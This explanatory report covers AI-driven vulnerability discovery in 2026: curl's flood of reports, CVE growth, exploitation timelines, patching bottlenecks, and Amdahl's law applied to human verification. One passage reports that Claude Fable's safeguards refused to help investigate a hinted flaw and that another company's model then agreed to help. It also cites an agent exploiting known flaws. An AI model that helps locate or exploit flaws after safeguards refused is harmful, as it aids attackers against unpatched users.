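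His comparison of severity ratings is stronger evidence of a problem. Among findings that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that high. Most of the maintainers' ratings come from published advisories, so the comparison mostly leaves out flaws they thought too minor for an advisory. Claude may overrate those even more.

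Schneier was right about the patches in June, and a share of one in eight is still low. Maintainers may be receiving reports faster than they can deal with them, which would explain the low share without anything suspicious in the data. His claim about Mythos Preview is harder to defend in general, because it was the first model to complete either of AISI's simulated networks. He may still be right about particular programs, such as curl, whose lead developer saw no sign that the model found more advanced flaws than earlier AI tools had.

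### curl's false reports, and then its real ones

curl is a program and software library for transferring data over the internet. Phones, cars, televisions and game consoles contain perhaps thirty billion copies of it. Daniel Stenberg, who founded the project almost thirty years ago, described what AI had done to its security work in a talk on 6 October 2026.

The trouble began with false reports. Stenberg's slides, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), describe one that blamed a nonexistent function for a crash that never happened and included made-up debugging output as evidence. According to Stenberg, about 20% of submissions to curl in the first half of 2025 were "AI slop" like this, and only about 5% of all submissions were genuine vulnerabilities. Curl had paid over $100,000 in rewards for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities since 2019, but Stenberg announced that the payments would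 stop at the end of January 2026 to discourage junk reports.

The false reports nearly stopped that spring, but probably not only because of the money. The models had improved, and so had the reports from people using them. *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) describes a sharp change beginning in March, when reports became more numerous and more accurate.

*From suspicion to published curl CVE*, by Stenberg (2025), mentions that a team of seven maintainers handled three or four reports a week. Stenberg told readers of his weekly email that on 14 May 2026 the team received 18 reports in 24 hours, as many as it would have received in two months two years earlier. He said about ten arrived every day for several days in late October.

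Accurate reports take longer to handle than false ones. A maintainer can quickly dismiss a report about a function that doesn't exist, but a plausible one takes hours or days to assess. Somebody has to reproduce the problem, work out what an attacker could gain from it, find out which versions it affects, and discuss it with the person who reported it. Confirmed vulnerabilities then need a patch and a detailed public advisory. According to Stenberg's slides, the fix itself is usually quick.

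Stenberg wrote in the spring that he was spending nearly all his days on security reports and that his wife was worried about his hours. In July the project stopped accepting reports for a month. He called this possibly its best decision in a long while, because the maintainers could rest and return to improving the program.

By September the queue was long again. Stenberg reported that the 2 September release came with ten new CVEs, and that the team had to stop assessing reports for a few days to prepare it. The next release, on 14 October, fixed 22 vulnerabilities. One of them was only the third since 2021 that the project had rated high severity.

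Later that month the curl team changed its rules so that more people could help. From 26 October, people had to report flaws of low or medium severity on curl's public website for code and bugs (Stenberg, 2026, *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*). More than 90% of submissions in recent years were below high severity. Stenberg acknowledges that reporting minor flaws publicly gives attackers more time to exploit them, but he saw no way to avoid it.

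### Real bugs that threaten nobody

In October a curl maintainer signed the project up for OSS Scanner, a free service in which Anthropic searches open-source programs for flaws. Stenberg (2026) recounts in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the team received a single email with 45 claimed vulnerabilities on 5 November. Anthropic had rated one as medium severity and the other 44 as low.

The team spent the following days working through all 45 reports. According to Stenberg, the team judged that five were low-severity vulnerabilities, 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs, and one was completely wrong.

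Two different success rates follow from those numbers. The scanner was right that something was wrong with the code in 41 of 45 cases, or 91%, which is close to the 94.2% on Anthropic's dashboard. But curl agreed that the problem was a vulnerability in only 11% of cases. Earlier AI-assisted reviews of curl had similar results:

| Review | Issues reported | Vulnerabilities confirmed by curl |
|---|---|---|
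| Mythos Preview, May 2026 | 5 | 1 |
| Trail of Bits with OpenAI, June 2026 | 22 | 1 |
| OSS Scanner, November 2026 | 45 | 5 |

The middle row, from Stenberg, is less comparable because the 22 issues were a mixed list that included unclear documentation. It would also be unfair to apply the 11% to other programs. People and automated tools had searched curl for years, and earlier AI tools had led to 200 to 300 fixes, so the easier flaws were probably gone. The project had also raised its standard for calling something a low-severity vulnerability.

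It raised that standard partly because, as Stenberg points out, security teams around the world have to check and update their copies of curl after each new CVE. Many recent reports involve strange combinations of settings that real applications are unlikely to use. Treating these as vulnerabilities would cause a lot of updating and protect almost nobody.

Deciding whether a bug is a vulnerability can take far longer than fixing it. One reported bug could make curl accept the wrong security certificate, but only for a website whose name began with a dot. The internet's naming system doesn't allow such names, so an attacker would normally have needed access to the victim's own machine or network. curl fixed the bug on 8 December 2025. The person who reported it wanted a CVE and appealed in February to MITRE, the organization that runs the CVE programme. MITRE asked curl for its reasoning three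 times before agreeing on 24 June 2026, more than six months after the fix, that the bug wasn't a vulnerability.

Stenberg thinks AI models are still poor at distinguishing bugs from vulnerabilities and at judging severity, though he says the same of human reporters. CNCF recommends giving an AI model the project's threat model with each report and asking which part of it the flaw would violate. That could remove many weak reports with little effort, if the project has a good threat model.

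His talk also quotes an example from the company Contrast Security of how expensive human triage can be. An AI scan of a business application with 1.8 million lines of code cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At half an hour each, a security engineer would need 1,780 hours to review them, which Contrast prices at $128,000. That is about 400 times the cost of the scan, and it doesn't include any fixes. The half-hour is an assumption, and a low one compared with the hours or days that curl spends on a report. But most companies would save money by reviewing only the 1,000 findings that the scan rated high severity.

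### A hundred thousand CVEs

Stenberg's slides list more than two dozen other projects that have had too many reports, including the Linux kernel, Firefox, Python and Wireshark. Hendrix and Faler (2026) report in *Bugmageddon?* that the number of vulnerabilities published in 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November. That was more than double the total for all of 2025 and far above forecasts.

The number of CVEs can double without software becoming twice as dangerous, because most of these flaws existed before anyone reported them and, as Stenberg observes, newly found flaws tend to be less serious. The count also depends on what people choose to record. Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu Linux, explains in a post quoted in Slashdot's *AI Finds So Many Linux Bugs* (2026) that the Linux kernel's developers assign their own CVEs and give them to almost any bug that could affect a running system.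 But they adopted that policy in 2024, so it can't by itself explain why the total doubled in 2026.

The volume of flaws makes it harder for users to know which updates are urgent. Many organizations rely on the US National Vulnerability Database, which adds severity scores and lists of affected products to CVE entries, but it now limits this analysis. Users can turn instead to the software's developers, who don't always provide the same information. The curl project, for example, publishes one of four severity levels and leaves numerical scores to others.

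Microsoft's monthly updates have grown as well. Microsoft fixed a near-record 167 security flaws in one update in spring 2026, according to Stenberg's slides, and a record 622 in July, according to Hendrix and Faler. Counts of Microsoft's fixes often differ because some include flaws in its cloud services, which users don't have to patch, or in Chromium, the Google-maintained code behind its Edge browser. Neither source breaks down its figure, so Microsoft's own fixes may have grown by less than the factor of 3.7 that the two numbers imply. Other companies also reported large increases in spring 2026. Google's Chrome browser had 127 security fixes, up from 30, and Apple addressed at least 52 vulnerabilities, up from 20.

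Some organizations have responded by releasing fixes more often. Canonical is moving Ubuntu's kernel updates to a two-week cycle. It also aims to give users a safe workaround while they wait for a patch, or tell them clearly that there isn't one, within 24 to 48 hours of a flaw becoming public. A workaround, such as switching off a vulnerable feature, can protect a system sooner than a patch could, but somebody still has to apply it.

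The pressure may be easing in places. Hendrix and Faler note that Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux kernel development, saw signs in early November that the flood of patches had peaked. That same week, curl was assessing its 45 reports from Anthropic.

### From a released patch to a protected user

The high-severity flaw that curl fixed in October shows how long the last stages can take even when a project hurries. An Anthropic researcher found it with OSS Scanner and reported it on 15 September. Curl sometimes kept using memory after releasing it. In theory, a malicious server could place its own instructions in that memory and run them on the computer of someone uploading a file to it. Stenberg thought a crash was much more likely, because the attack required so many conditions to be right.

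The curl team confirmed the flaw within hours. It then brought the next release forward by two weeks, and users received the fix on 14 October, 29 days after the report. The team could have released it sooner, but it wanted to follow its normal procedures and avoid introducing new mistakes. Rushed updates can cause failures, and some people blamed them for several large outages in November.

Many people who needed the new version don't know they use curl. Stenberg describes a meeting with a large US power infrastructure company whose security scanner had found an outdated copy of curl's library on a Windows computer. The company asked him to update it. He couldn't, because another application had installed that copy, and only that application's makers knew how they had built it. A replacement from anyone else would probably have crashed the program. The company had to find out which application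 it was and ask its makers for a new version.

Applications often contain many open-source components, some of which contain others. Zorz (2026) explains in *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* that each affected component needs its own patch and release, one after another. If a library is inside a second library, which is inside an application, the user may have to wait for three groups of developers. Large organizations then have to find and update every affected machine. According to Hendrix and Faler, Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch the flaws Mythos had found.

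### Which step is slowest?

Confirming that a bug exists is usually the quickest part of the human work. AI-written reports now often include a working demonstration, which was once among the hardest parts of a report to produce. Anthropic has a large backlog of unreviewed candidates because it has too few reviewers for so many findings, not because each one takes long to confirm.

Judging how important a flaw is seems to take more of the maintainers' time than writing the fix. The clearest evidence is curl's experience, and it is consistent with how quickly companies patched their own code. This is less certain for other projects. Anthropic's figures can't show which task takes longer, because a reported flaw without a patch may be waiting for someone to read the report, assess the risk or write the code, or the maintainers may have decided not to fix it.

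Installing the fix probably takes the longest in calendar time. It can't start until the earlier steps are finished, it may depend on several companies in turn, and some copies of old software never receive an update. Anthropic's dashboard tracks flaws only until a patch is released. Measuring how much safer its search has made people would also require knowing how many of them have installed the 629 patches.

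## Does slow checking hold back attackers as much as defenders?

Slow checking probably holds back attackers less than defenders. Attackers can find out which flaws work by trying them, and ignore the rest. Defenders have to judge every report, fix the real flaws without breaking anything else, and get people to install the fixes. But attackers have other limits, and the number of flaws that researchers have seen them use grew much more slowly in 2026 than the number published.

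### Trying a flaw and judging a report

The 2026 flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs much of the web, show how much faster attackers can move than defenders. According to a timeline quoted by Willison, the security company Wiz found the first flaw on 19 August with the help of AI models. By 21 August it had confirmed that someone without a password could use the flaw to run commands on sites built with Drupal and WordPress, two popular publishing systems. Wiz reported the problem on 24 August. PHP's developers acknowledged the report four weeks later and released patches on 21 October, 58 days after receiving it. An attacker as skilled as Wiz could have been ready to exploit the flaw in two days, although the timeline doesn't show that any attacker was.

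Being able to try flaws helps attackers most when useful flaws are common. In November, curl's maintainers had to assess all 45 reports from Anthropic's scanner, and agreed that five were vulnerabilities. An attacker who tried the same 45 in random order would need about eight attempts on average to reach one of the five. But all five were low severity, so an attacker might have no use for them. If only one flaw in the list were useful, the average would rise to 23 attempts, and if none were, all 45 attempts would be wasted.

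Filippo Valsorda, who used to lead security for Google's programming language Go, thinks attackers probably have the same triage bottleneck as defenders, since both can run the same models and get the same mixture of real and imaginary flaws (*Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, 2026). Some evidence supports this. VulnCheck (2026) tracked more than 14,400 exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw) for vulnerabilities published in 2025, and much of the growth came from AI-generated code, some of which didn't work. Still, one failed test may be enough for an attacker to discard a broken exploit, while a maintainer can spend hours on a plausible report.

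A working exploit is also only part of an attack. Recorded Future's *AI Hype vs. Reality* notes that attackers need an exploit to be reliable, match a worthwhile target and fit into a larger plan. Many attackers don't use a software flaw at all. *IR trends Q3 2026* (Johnson, 2026) reports that phishing, or tricking people into giving access, was the most common way in among the incidents that Cisco's security group Talos handled that quarter. Three quarters earlier, attacks on flaws in internet-facing applications were the most common, at nearly 40% of cases (Cisco Talos, *IR trends Q4 2025*).

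### How soon attackers use a flaw

Published estimates of the time to exploitation range from minus seven days to 80 days, mainly because they measure different things.

The negative number comes from Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), which estimates the average time between a patch and the first attack. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives the same measure as 63 days in 2018, −1 in 2024 and −7 in 2025. A few very early attacks can make the average negative even if most attacks come after the patch. For example, if attackers exploited one flaw 100 days before its patch and nine others three days after theirs, the average would be about −7.

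VulnCheck starts from the publication of the CVE and includes old flaws that attackers have only now begun to use. By this measure the median fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* (2026). The counts in VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) give a fuller picture:

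| First known exploitation | 2025 (884 flaws) | First half of 2026 (495 flaws) |
|---|---|---|
| On or before CVE publication | 29% | 23% |
| 1–31 days after | 9% | 15% |
| 32–365 days after | 26% | 32% |
| 1–2 years after | 10% | 11% |
| More than 2 years after | 26% | 19% |

The share that attackers exploited within a month of publication hardly changed, from about 38% in 2025 to 39% in 2026. The median fell partly because the share of very old flaws shrank, which would lower the median even if attackers were no faster with new ones. The drop from 29% to 23% in the top row is good news for defenders, but it only reverses the previous year's rise from 23.6% in 2024 (Garrity, 2026, *State of Exploitation 2026*).

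The security company Rapid7 reports a much shorter time for severe flaws, an average of three days from public disclosure in the third quarter of 2026 (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). That average can't include many flaws from earlier years, because even a few would raise it to months. It is still the most relevant of these figures for someone who runs a server on the open internet, because 34 of the 43 severe flaws that Rapid7 saw attackers exploit for the first time required neither a login nor any action by a user. A company that installs updates once a month would often be too late.

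### When a clue is enough

Coordinated disclosure assumes that attackers can't do much until the details are public. Anil Madhavapeddy, a computer scientist at Cambridge who helps maintain the programming language OCaml, argues that this is no longer true. In August 2026 he posted a security fix publicly so that more people could review it before the release. He reports that within about ten minutes his own website was receiving probes for that kind of flaw (Madhavapeddy 2026, *Just a rumour of a bug is enough*).

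Automated scanners probe websites for common flaws all the time, so the timing could be a coincidence. His own experiment is better evidence, because in it an AI agent could discover the flaw if he told it roughly what the problem was about. Claude Fable's safeguards had stopped it from helping him investigate the code, but another company's model agreed to help.

Madhavapeddy also cites an experiment by Fang and colleagues, in which an agent running GPT-4 exploited 87% of 15 known flaws when it had their published descriptions, but only 7% without them. A stronger model might need less help from the descriptions, or none, in which case hiding them would protect users less.

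The patch also gives attackers a clue, since it shows what the developers changed. Dontje (2026) warns in *There's only so much code* that attackers can analyse patches faster with AI. So releasing a patch protects people who install it but can increase the danger to those who don't.

The case against secrecy is strongest for minor flaws. Josh Bressers, who writes about open-source security, supports curl's decision to take reports of such flaws in public. In *Dear Open Source Developers* (2026), he explains that volunteers working on a secret fix can't use their public testing systems or ask the wider community to review it. They also have to keep track of who knows what about every open report.

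Advance warning can still help with serious flaws. In *Your Embargo-Breaking Blog Post Isn’t Security Research. It’s Marketing Bullshit*, Space Rogue (2026) says his employer, Semgrep, used advance notice to prepare protections for its customers. Another company then published the details about six hours early, before the vendor had released a patch. Such preparation helps even if some attackers have already found the flaw. Madhavapeddy's experience is mainly an argument against leaving a fix in public for days before releasing it. Maintainers could avoid that by keeping the fix private or releasing it sooner.

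### Does the urgent work grow with the total?

The main argument against alarm is that attackers exploit very few published flaws. Recorded Future saw them exploit 446 in 2025, less than 1% of the number researchers disclosed that year (nearly 50,000).

*AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that FIRST, an association of security response teams, argued earlier that year that the patching burden would stay flat because the small share of flaws needing urgent action was holding steady. But if the total number of flaws doubled, a steady share would still mean twice as much work.

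The share of CVEs that attackers are known to have exploited fell by about a third in 2026, not by half. *The Q3 Vulnerability Pulse* (Rosendahl, 2026) compares the figures up to the end of September with the year before. The number of CVEs rose by 105%, while additions to the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) catalogue of exploited flaws rose by 37%. The urgent work still grew, though not much faster than in the previous year, when additions rose by 30%.

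VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) also shows a decline, from 1.9 exploited flaws per 100 new CVEs in the first half of 2025 to 1.4 a year later. But we can't count on a further fall, because Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report Infographic* shows that the exploited share of newly disclosed severe flaws rose from under 0.1% in 2022 to 0.8% in 2025.

Microsoft's updates now show a large gap between how many flaws are found and how many are exploited. Microsoft averaged about 100 advisories a month before June but issued 975 in September, and attackers had exploited three of those flaws by 20 October. The October update had 1,415, and attackers had exploited one when it came out (Hinton, 2026, *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*). The number exploited could still rise, since attackers took more than 80 days to exploit half of the flaws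 in VulnCheck's count.

Flaws credited to AI don't seem unusually dangerous so far. VulnCheck found evidence that 14 of 1,061 (1.3%) had been exploited. But the sample includes only reported flaws, and people usually report flaws so that developers can fix them. Flaws that attackers find with AI and keep to themselves aren't counted.

Rapid7 has a more direct measure of attackers' use of AI. Only 8% of the threat reports it tracked mentioned AI as part of an attack, and in the documented cases people still chose the targets. The measure is incomplete because investigators may not be able to tell whether an attacker used AI to write an exploit.

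### What defenders can speed up

Defenders can save the most work by deciding which fixes can wait. At VulnCheck's ratio of 1.4 exploited flaws per 100, a defender who treated every new flaw as urgent would install roughly 70 fixes for each flaw that attackers use. Bressers notes that CISA, in a recent directive, tells organizations to patch according to actual risk instead of general severity.

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), a common tool, estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. It doesn't catch everything, and GCVE's *KEV catalogs* lists 227 flaws that attackers have used but that currently score below 1%. Some of these low scores may be reasonable, because a flaw that attackers used years ago may no longer interest them. Defenders can still treat any flaw in CISA's catalogue as urgent, whatever its score.

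Faster checking of new reports would not help with old flaws that people never patched. Rosendahl found that a third of the flaws CISA listed as exploited had CVE numbers from 2025 or earlier, and he takes this as a sign of slow patching.

AI can both find flaws and patch them, but there is little public evidence of how often its patches are right. In the 2025 final of a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, AI systems found 54 flaws that the organizers had planted and patched 43 of them. Automatic tests determined whether those patches worked, but a maintainer also has to consider programs that may rely on the old behaviour. Justin Cappos, a computer scientist at New York University, said in November that AI was not quite as good at fixing flaws as at exploiting them.

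One maintainer's experience suggests that AI patches save less time than they could. Nick Craig-Wood maintains rclone, a program for copying files to online storage. According to Willison (2026), the project received about 20 security reports in its first ten years and then more than 40 in one month. About three-quarters contained something that needed attention. Craig-Wood used AI to sort the reports and draft fixes, but reviewing them still took "a huge amount" of his time. He also had to wait three or four weeks for each CVE number, up from two or three days.

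Even large companies have struggled to keep up. In May a Microsoft manager described "a mad dash" to patch flaws because Mythos Preview was finding them faster than engineers could fix them, according to a ProPublica investigation republished by Techdirt. In April alone the model had found 90 critical flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents.

Automatic updates can shorten the last step if the developer controls the user's copy. Google sends frequent small updates directly to Chrome users. Madhavapeddy can't do this for OCaml, because other people build its libraries into their own software. Automatic updates also spread a bad patch faster, so developers who use them have more reason to test carefully or release to a few users first.

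### The cost of haste

Many organizations delay fixes because they worry about breaking something. In a survey of 308 security practitioners, 28% gave this as the reason and 22% blamed a lack of time, according to OpenSSF's *The AI Security Gap Hiding in Software Maintenance* (2026). If the first group is right about the risk, finding vulnerabilities and writing patches faster won't help them much. They need better ways to test and undo updates.

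A series of outages in November 2026 made that worry look reasonable, but *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the government and the affected companies found no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them. On 11 November, Microsoft's email and other workplace services failed around the world. Two days later, a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration stopped departures across the US for more than four hours, the longest such stop in 25 years. JPMorgan Chase, Apple, Marriott and the NSA had problems the following week.

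Only the NSA outage has a clear connection to AI-found flaws. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, said some systems had failed to restart after staff patched the PHP flaws. Microsoft said AI did not cause its outage, which it traced partly to a hidden defect in a network fix it had begun installing in the summer. It hasn't said what the fix was for. Apple blamed an internal update and JPMorgan a software bug, both of which can happen without any rush to patch. The outages are therefore weak evidence that patching in general has become more dangerous. Better evidence would come from comparing the share of security updates that caused failures before and after the flood of reports began.

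Some organizations can also pay to fix flaws faster, though volunteer projects like curl and rclone can't hire on the scale that a large bank can. Bank of America hired about 1,000 contractors in the second quarter of 2026 to help some 3,000 of its own technical staff fix flaws that Mythos and other AI models had found, according to Faridi (2026), in *Bank Of America Engages Contractors To Address Software Weaknesses*. Brian Moynihan, the bank's chief executive, was worried that it couldn't deal with them all quickly enough. He put the cost at more than $200 million, but that also covers work on money-laundering controls, and he didn't separate the two, according to CBINEWS's *美国银行为修补Mythos发现的漏洞，招募1000名合同工* (2026). He expects the cost to fall once the bank has worked through the first wave of flaws.

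## How much can slow checking limit the gains from faster discovery?

Slow checking can cancel most of the gain from faster discovery if people still do all the checking at their old speed. If checking takes a fifth of the working time today, the whole process can never become more than five times faster, however fast discovery becomes. That limit rises quickly when computers take over some of the checking or when people have good reason to skip some of it. It could fall again if fewer people learn how to judge results.

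### Amdahl's law

Computer scientists use Amdahl's law to work out how much faster a program runs when only part of it speeds up. It applies equally well to research:

S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Here f is the share of the original time spent on the part that speeds up, s is how many times faster that part becomes, and S is the overall speedup.

Suppose a mathematician spends eight days finding a proof and two days checking it, so f, the share of time spent on finding, is 0.8. If AI makes the finding 100 times faster, it takes 0.08 days, and the whole job takes 2.08 days instead of ten, which is about 4.8 times faster. Even if AI found proofs instantly, the two days of checking would remain, so the whole job could be at most five times faster.

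Once discovery is fast, speeding up checking even modestly helps more than speeding up discovery much further. With discovery 100 times faster, making checking ten times faster as well would cut the job to 0.28 days, a gain of about 36 times. Making discovery 1,000 times faster instead of 100, with checking at its old speed, would raise the gain only from 4.8 to 4.98 times.

The limit depends heavily on the problem. People searched for the origin of the elliptic-curve seeds for years, and Valsorda confirmed the answer within two days, so faster discovery there could speed up the whole process by a factor in the hundreds before checking time became the limit.

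The example also assumes that the AI's proofs are right as often as the mathematician's. If only one in five is right, and a checker spends two days on each, a correct proof takes 5 × 2.08 = 10.4 days, which is longer than it takes without AI. The AI saves time only if more than about 21% of its proofs are right, unless the wrong ones are quicker to reject. A filter like OSVerify can therefore save a lot of work even though it can't certify a proof.

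Amdahl's law leaves out the option of spending more to relieve a bottleneck. Benjamin Jones's *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025) models a laboratory that can move its budget between tasks. The rate of progress here is a kind of average of the laboratory's output on each task, and a parameter θ sets how much the weakest tasks count. Amdahl's law corresponds to θ = −1, the harmonic mean, and Jones cites estimates that put the median scientific or technological field at about that value.

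For θ = −1, if machines account for a share x of spending and become λ times as productive, the rate of progress rises by a factor of

1 / (1 − x(1 − 1/√λ))²

With x = 0.8 and λ = 100, this gives a speedup of 12.8 times, compared with 4.8 times if the laboratory did not change its budget. The bottleneck is still severe when machines do less of the work. With x = 1/3, a typical non-labour share of research spending, even infinitely productive machines would speed up progress only 2.25 times.

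Automating more tasks brings much larger gains. If infinitely productive AI also took over a quarter of the tasks people do now, progress would be four times as fast, and if it took over 90% of them, 225 times as fast. Jones therefore thinks superintelligent AI could speed up pure mathematics and software design enormously, because nearly all the work is thinking, but might help much less in particle physics or drug development, which need experiments. Security falls somewhere in between, since writing a patch is mostly thinking but installing it on other people's machines is not.

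### How long would the backlog take to clear?

When results arrive faster than people can deal with them, a backlog builds up. It grows each day by the number of arrivals minus the number of completions. Anthropic published its first totals for open-source flaws on 22 May 2026, and the Anthropic figures for 2 November came 164 days later:

| | 22 May | 2 November | Average change per day |
|---|---|---|---|
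| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 | +21.3 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 | +3.2 |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 | +18.0 |

At 3.2 patches a day, clearing the remaining 4,458 flaws would take nearly four years, even if Anthropic reported no more. If it kept reporting 21 a day, the backlog would keep growing unless maintainers worked about 6.6 times as fast.

The four-year figure assumes that maintainers keep patching at the same rate. If their rate doubled every six months, they would clear the same backlog in about 16 months. The flaws are spread over 680 projects, up from 281 in May, so the average project has between six and seven waiting. Many projects could clear their own lists in weeks, while others might never do so.

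The calculation overstates the problem because it misses some patches and counts reports that are false or that maintainers won't act on.

The four-year estimate also understates the wait, because it counts only flaws that Anthropic has reported. Adding the 4,147 confirmed flaws that Anthropic had not reported would extend the wait to more than seven years, although some are duplicates. Four years is a poor prediction for any particular flaw, but the known errors in the count are too small to explain the gap between 21 reports and three patches a day.

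Mathematics has a growing backlog of a less dangerous kind. Nee and colleagues counted 47,127 mathematics listings on arXiv in the first eight months of 2026, 11,820 more than in the same months of 2025. If mathematicians could properly absorb papers only at the rate they arrived in 2025, the extra ones would take almost three months to read. The number of potential readers is probably growing more slowly than the number of papers, because prolific authors are becoming more common. Between the two periods, the share of active authors with at least five submissions rose from 2.45% to 3.80%, and the share with at least ten rose from 0.21% to 0.49%.

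An unread paper does less harm than an unpatched flaw, and mathematicians have never read most papers closely. The greater risk is that good papers become harder to find among the rest. In *Could AI slow science?*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2025) use "production-progress paradox" for the worry that science can produce more papers without making more progress.

### The economic case for a bottleneck

Some economists think checking by people will limit the whole economy. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, compare two costs for each task. The cost of automating it falls as computing gets cheaper and AI developers collect more data. The cost of verifying the result depends on people:

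cost of verifying = wage × feedback time / experience

Feedback time is how long it takes to discover a mistake. A programmer sees some errors within milliseconds of compiling the code, while an investor may wait years to learn that a company was a bad bet. Experts can often spot a mistake without waiting, but they also cost more. If a checker with twice the experience needs half the time but earns three times as much per hour, each check costs 50% more.

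A firm uses AI for a task if that is cheaper than paying a person, and checks the result if it can afford to. The dangerous tasks are the ones AI can do cheaply but nobody can afford to check. Catalini and colleagues expect the number of these tasks to grow because computing can expand faster than the supply of experts. They also think firms will use AI for these tasks anyway, since other people will bear much of the harm if the work goes wrong.

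The model fits the early use of AI fairly well. Chatbots, image generators and short pieces of code became popular first, and users can check their output in seconds. Catalini and colleagues class mathematical proofs as easy to verify, so even on their account mathematics should be one of the fields where checking matters least.

Their central claim is partly true by definition. Once a check becomes automatic, as when a program has to pass a test, it counts in the model as execution instead of verification, so the kernels that accepted the Riemann proof were doing execution. Human verification is then whatever checking computers can't yet do, and it will look like the bottleneck however little of it is left. The model doesn't measure how much is left, which is what matters in practice.

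Charles Jones (2026) argues more broadly in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that what he calls weak links limit the gains from automation. A desktop computer has about 100 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times as productive. A person still has to decide which matrix to invert, even though the computer can invert it almost instantly. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) gives his example of software, which is about 2% of the US economy. By Amdahl's law, making it free would raise output by only about 2%. In another of his examples, AI replaces all cognitive labour, which makes up half of the economy's inputs, and output rises by 19%. Amdahl's law would allow output to double if those inputs became free, so he seems to assume even stronger bottlenecks.

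*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) estimates that if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, but machines had kept improving at the tasks they already did, 87% of the productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened. If research works the same way, automating the checking will eventually matter more than making discovery even faster.

In their simulations, future economic growth depends on how soon the last weak links disappear. If automation continues at its historical pace, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes, but not until around 2060.

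Critics mostly accept the bottleneck argument but disagree about the timing. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes much of the disagreement over AI and growth to how seriously economists take bottlenecks. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) notes that growth rises to 13% a year by 2040 in the fastest scenario Charles Jones considers. Bayesian Investor expects at least 30%, because he thinks automation will happen earlier.

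In mathematics, the evidence from 2026 supports the critics. Translating a major proof into Lean took years and was a bottleneck until AI cut the time to 30 hours. Installing security updates has not sped up nearly as much.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor explain that difference by arguing that people adopt AI slowly where mistakes are dangerous, because developers can't foresee everything that might go wrong. Their example is a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It had seemed accurate in the developer's tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. The tool's clues included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly "predicting" a diagnosis the doctor had already made.

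They also compare self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improve through a similar cycle of practice and correction, but developing them took more than two decades because developers couldn't safely let them crash millions of times. This argument applies well to updating the computers in a hospital or a power station, where a failed update can hurt people, but much less to writing a proof in Lean, where an AI can fail repeatedly without harming anyone.

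Charles Jones adds that weak links can make AI's risks arrive sooner than its benefits, because a hacker can do great damage by breaking one link, while improving an economy may require strengthening all of them.

### When to skip a check

People don't have to check everything. Checking is a waste of effort if

probability of an error × harm from the error < cost of checking

The rule assumes that the check would catch every error. If it would catch only half, the left-hand side should be halved.

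Anthropic's figures give one of the three numbers. Reviewers confirmed 94.2% of the findings they examined, so the probability of an error is 5.8%. Suppose the only harm from skipping the review is the time a maintainer wastes on a false report. The review is then worth skipping if a false report wastes less than about 17 times (1/0.058) the time the review takes. For a two-hour review, that is about 34 hours. A plausible report to curl takes hours or days to assess, so by this rule it is often better to send the finding straight to the maintainers.

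The answer depends on what counts as an error. The curl team accepted only five of its 45 November reports as vulnerabilities. If the team wanted only vulnerabilities, the probability of an error would be 89%, and a review would be worthwhile whenever a bad report wasted slightly more time than the review took. But most of the other reports described real bugs, which the team may still have wanted to know about.

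It also matters who bears the burden of checking. Anthropic pays for the outside reviews, while volunteers lose time to false reports. A company that considered only its own expenses would skip too many checks. Catalini and colleagues suggest making companies liable for the harm their AI systems cause, which would give them a reason to spend more on checking.

An average error rate can hide large differences between findings. Suppose that one finding in ten has a 40% chance of being wrong and the rest have a 2% chance, for an average of 5.8%. If a false report costs ten times as much as a review, applying the rule to the average means skipping every review, since 0.058 × 10 is less than 1. Applying it to each group means reviewing only the doubtful tenth, which would catch 69% of the errors with a tenth of the work of reviewing everything. It is hard to know which findings are doubtful, though,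 and a model that is confidently wrong won't help identify them.

Error rates vary, and so do the harm an error causes and the effort needed to check for it. Running a finished Lean proof through another kernel usually takes so little effort that there is rarely a reason to skip it. Asking a specialist to review 200 definitions takes much more work, and few theorems will justify it immediately.

As AI makes fewer errors, the rule will favour skipping more checks. This weakens the argument that checking must always hold back progress. But people who stop checking also stop learning how often the AI is wrong. They can solve most of this problem by checking a random sample. With an error rate of 5.8%, reviewing 300 findings would usually give an estimate within three percentage points of the true rate, however many thousands of findings there were.

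Checking a sample is much less useful for ruling out rare disasters. If 300 checks turn up no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 1%. That may be good enough for bug reports, but not for software that controls a power grid, where one error could cost far more than 100 times as much as a check.

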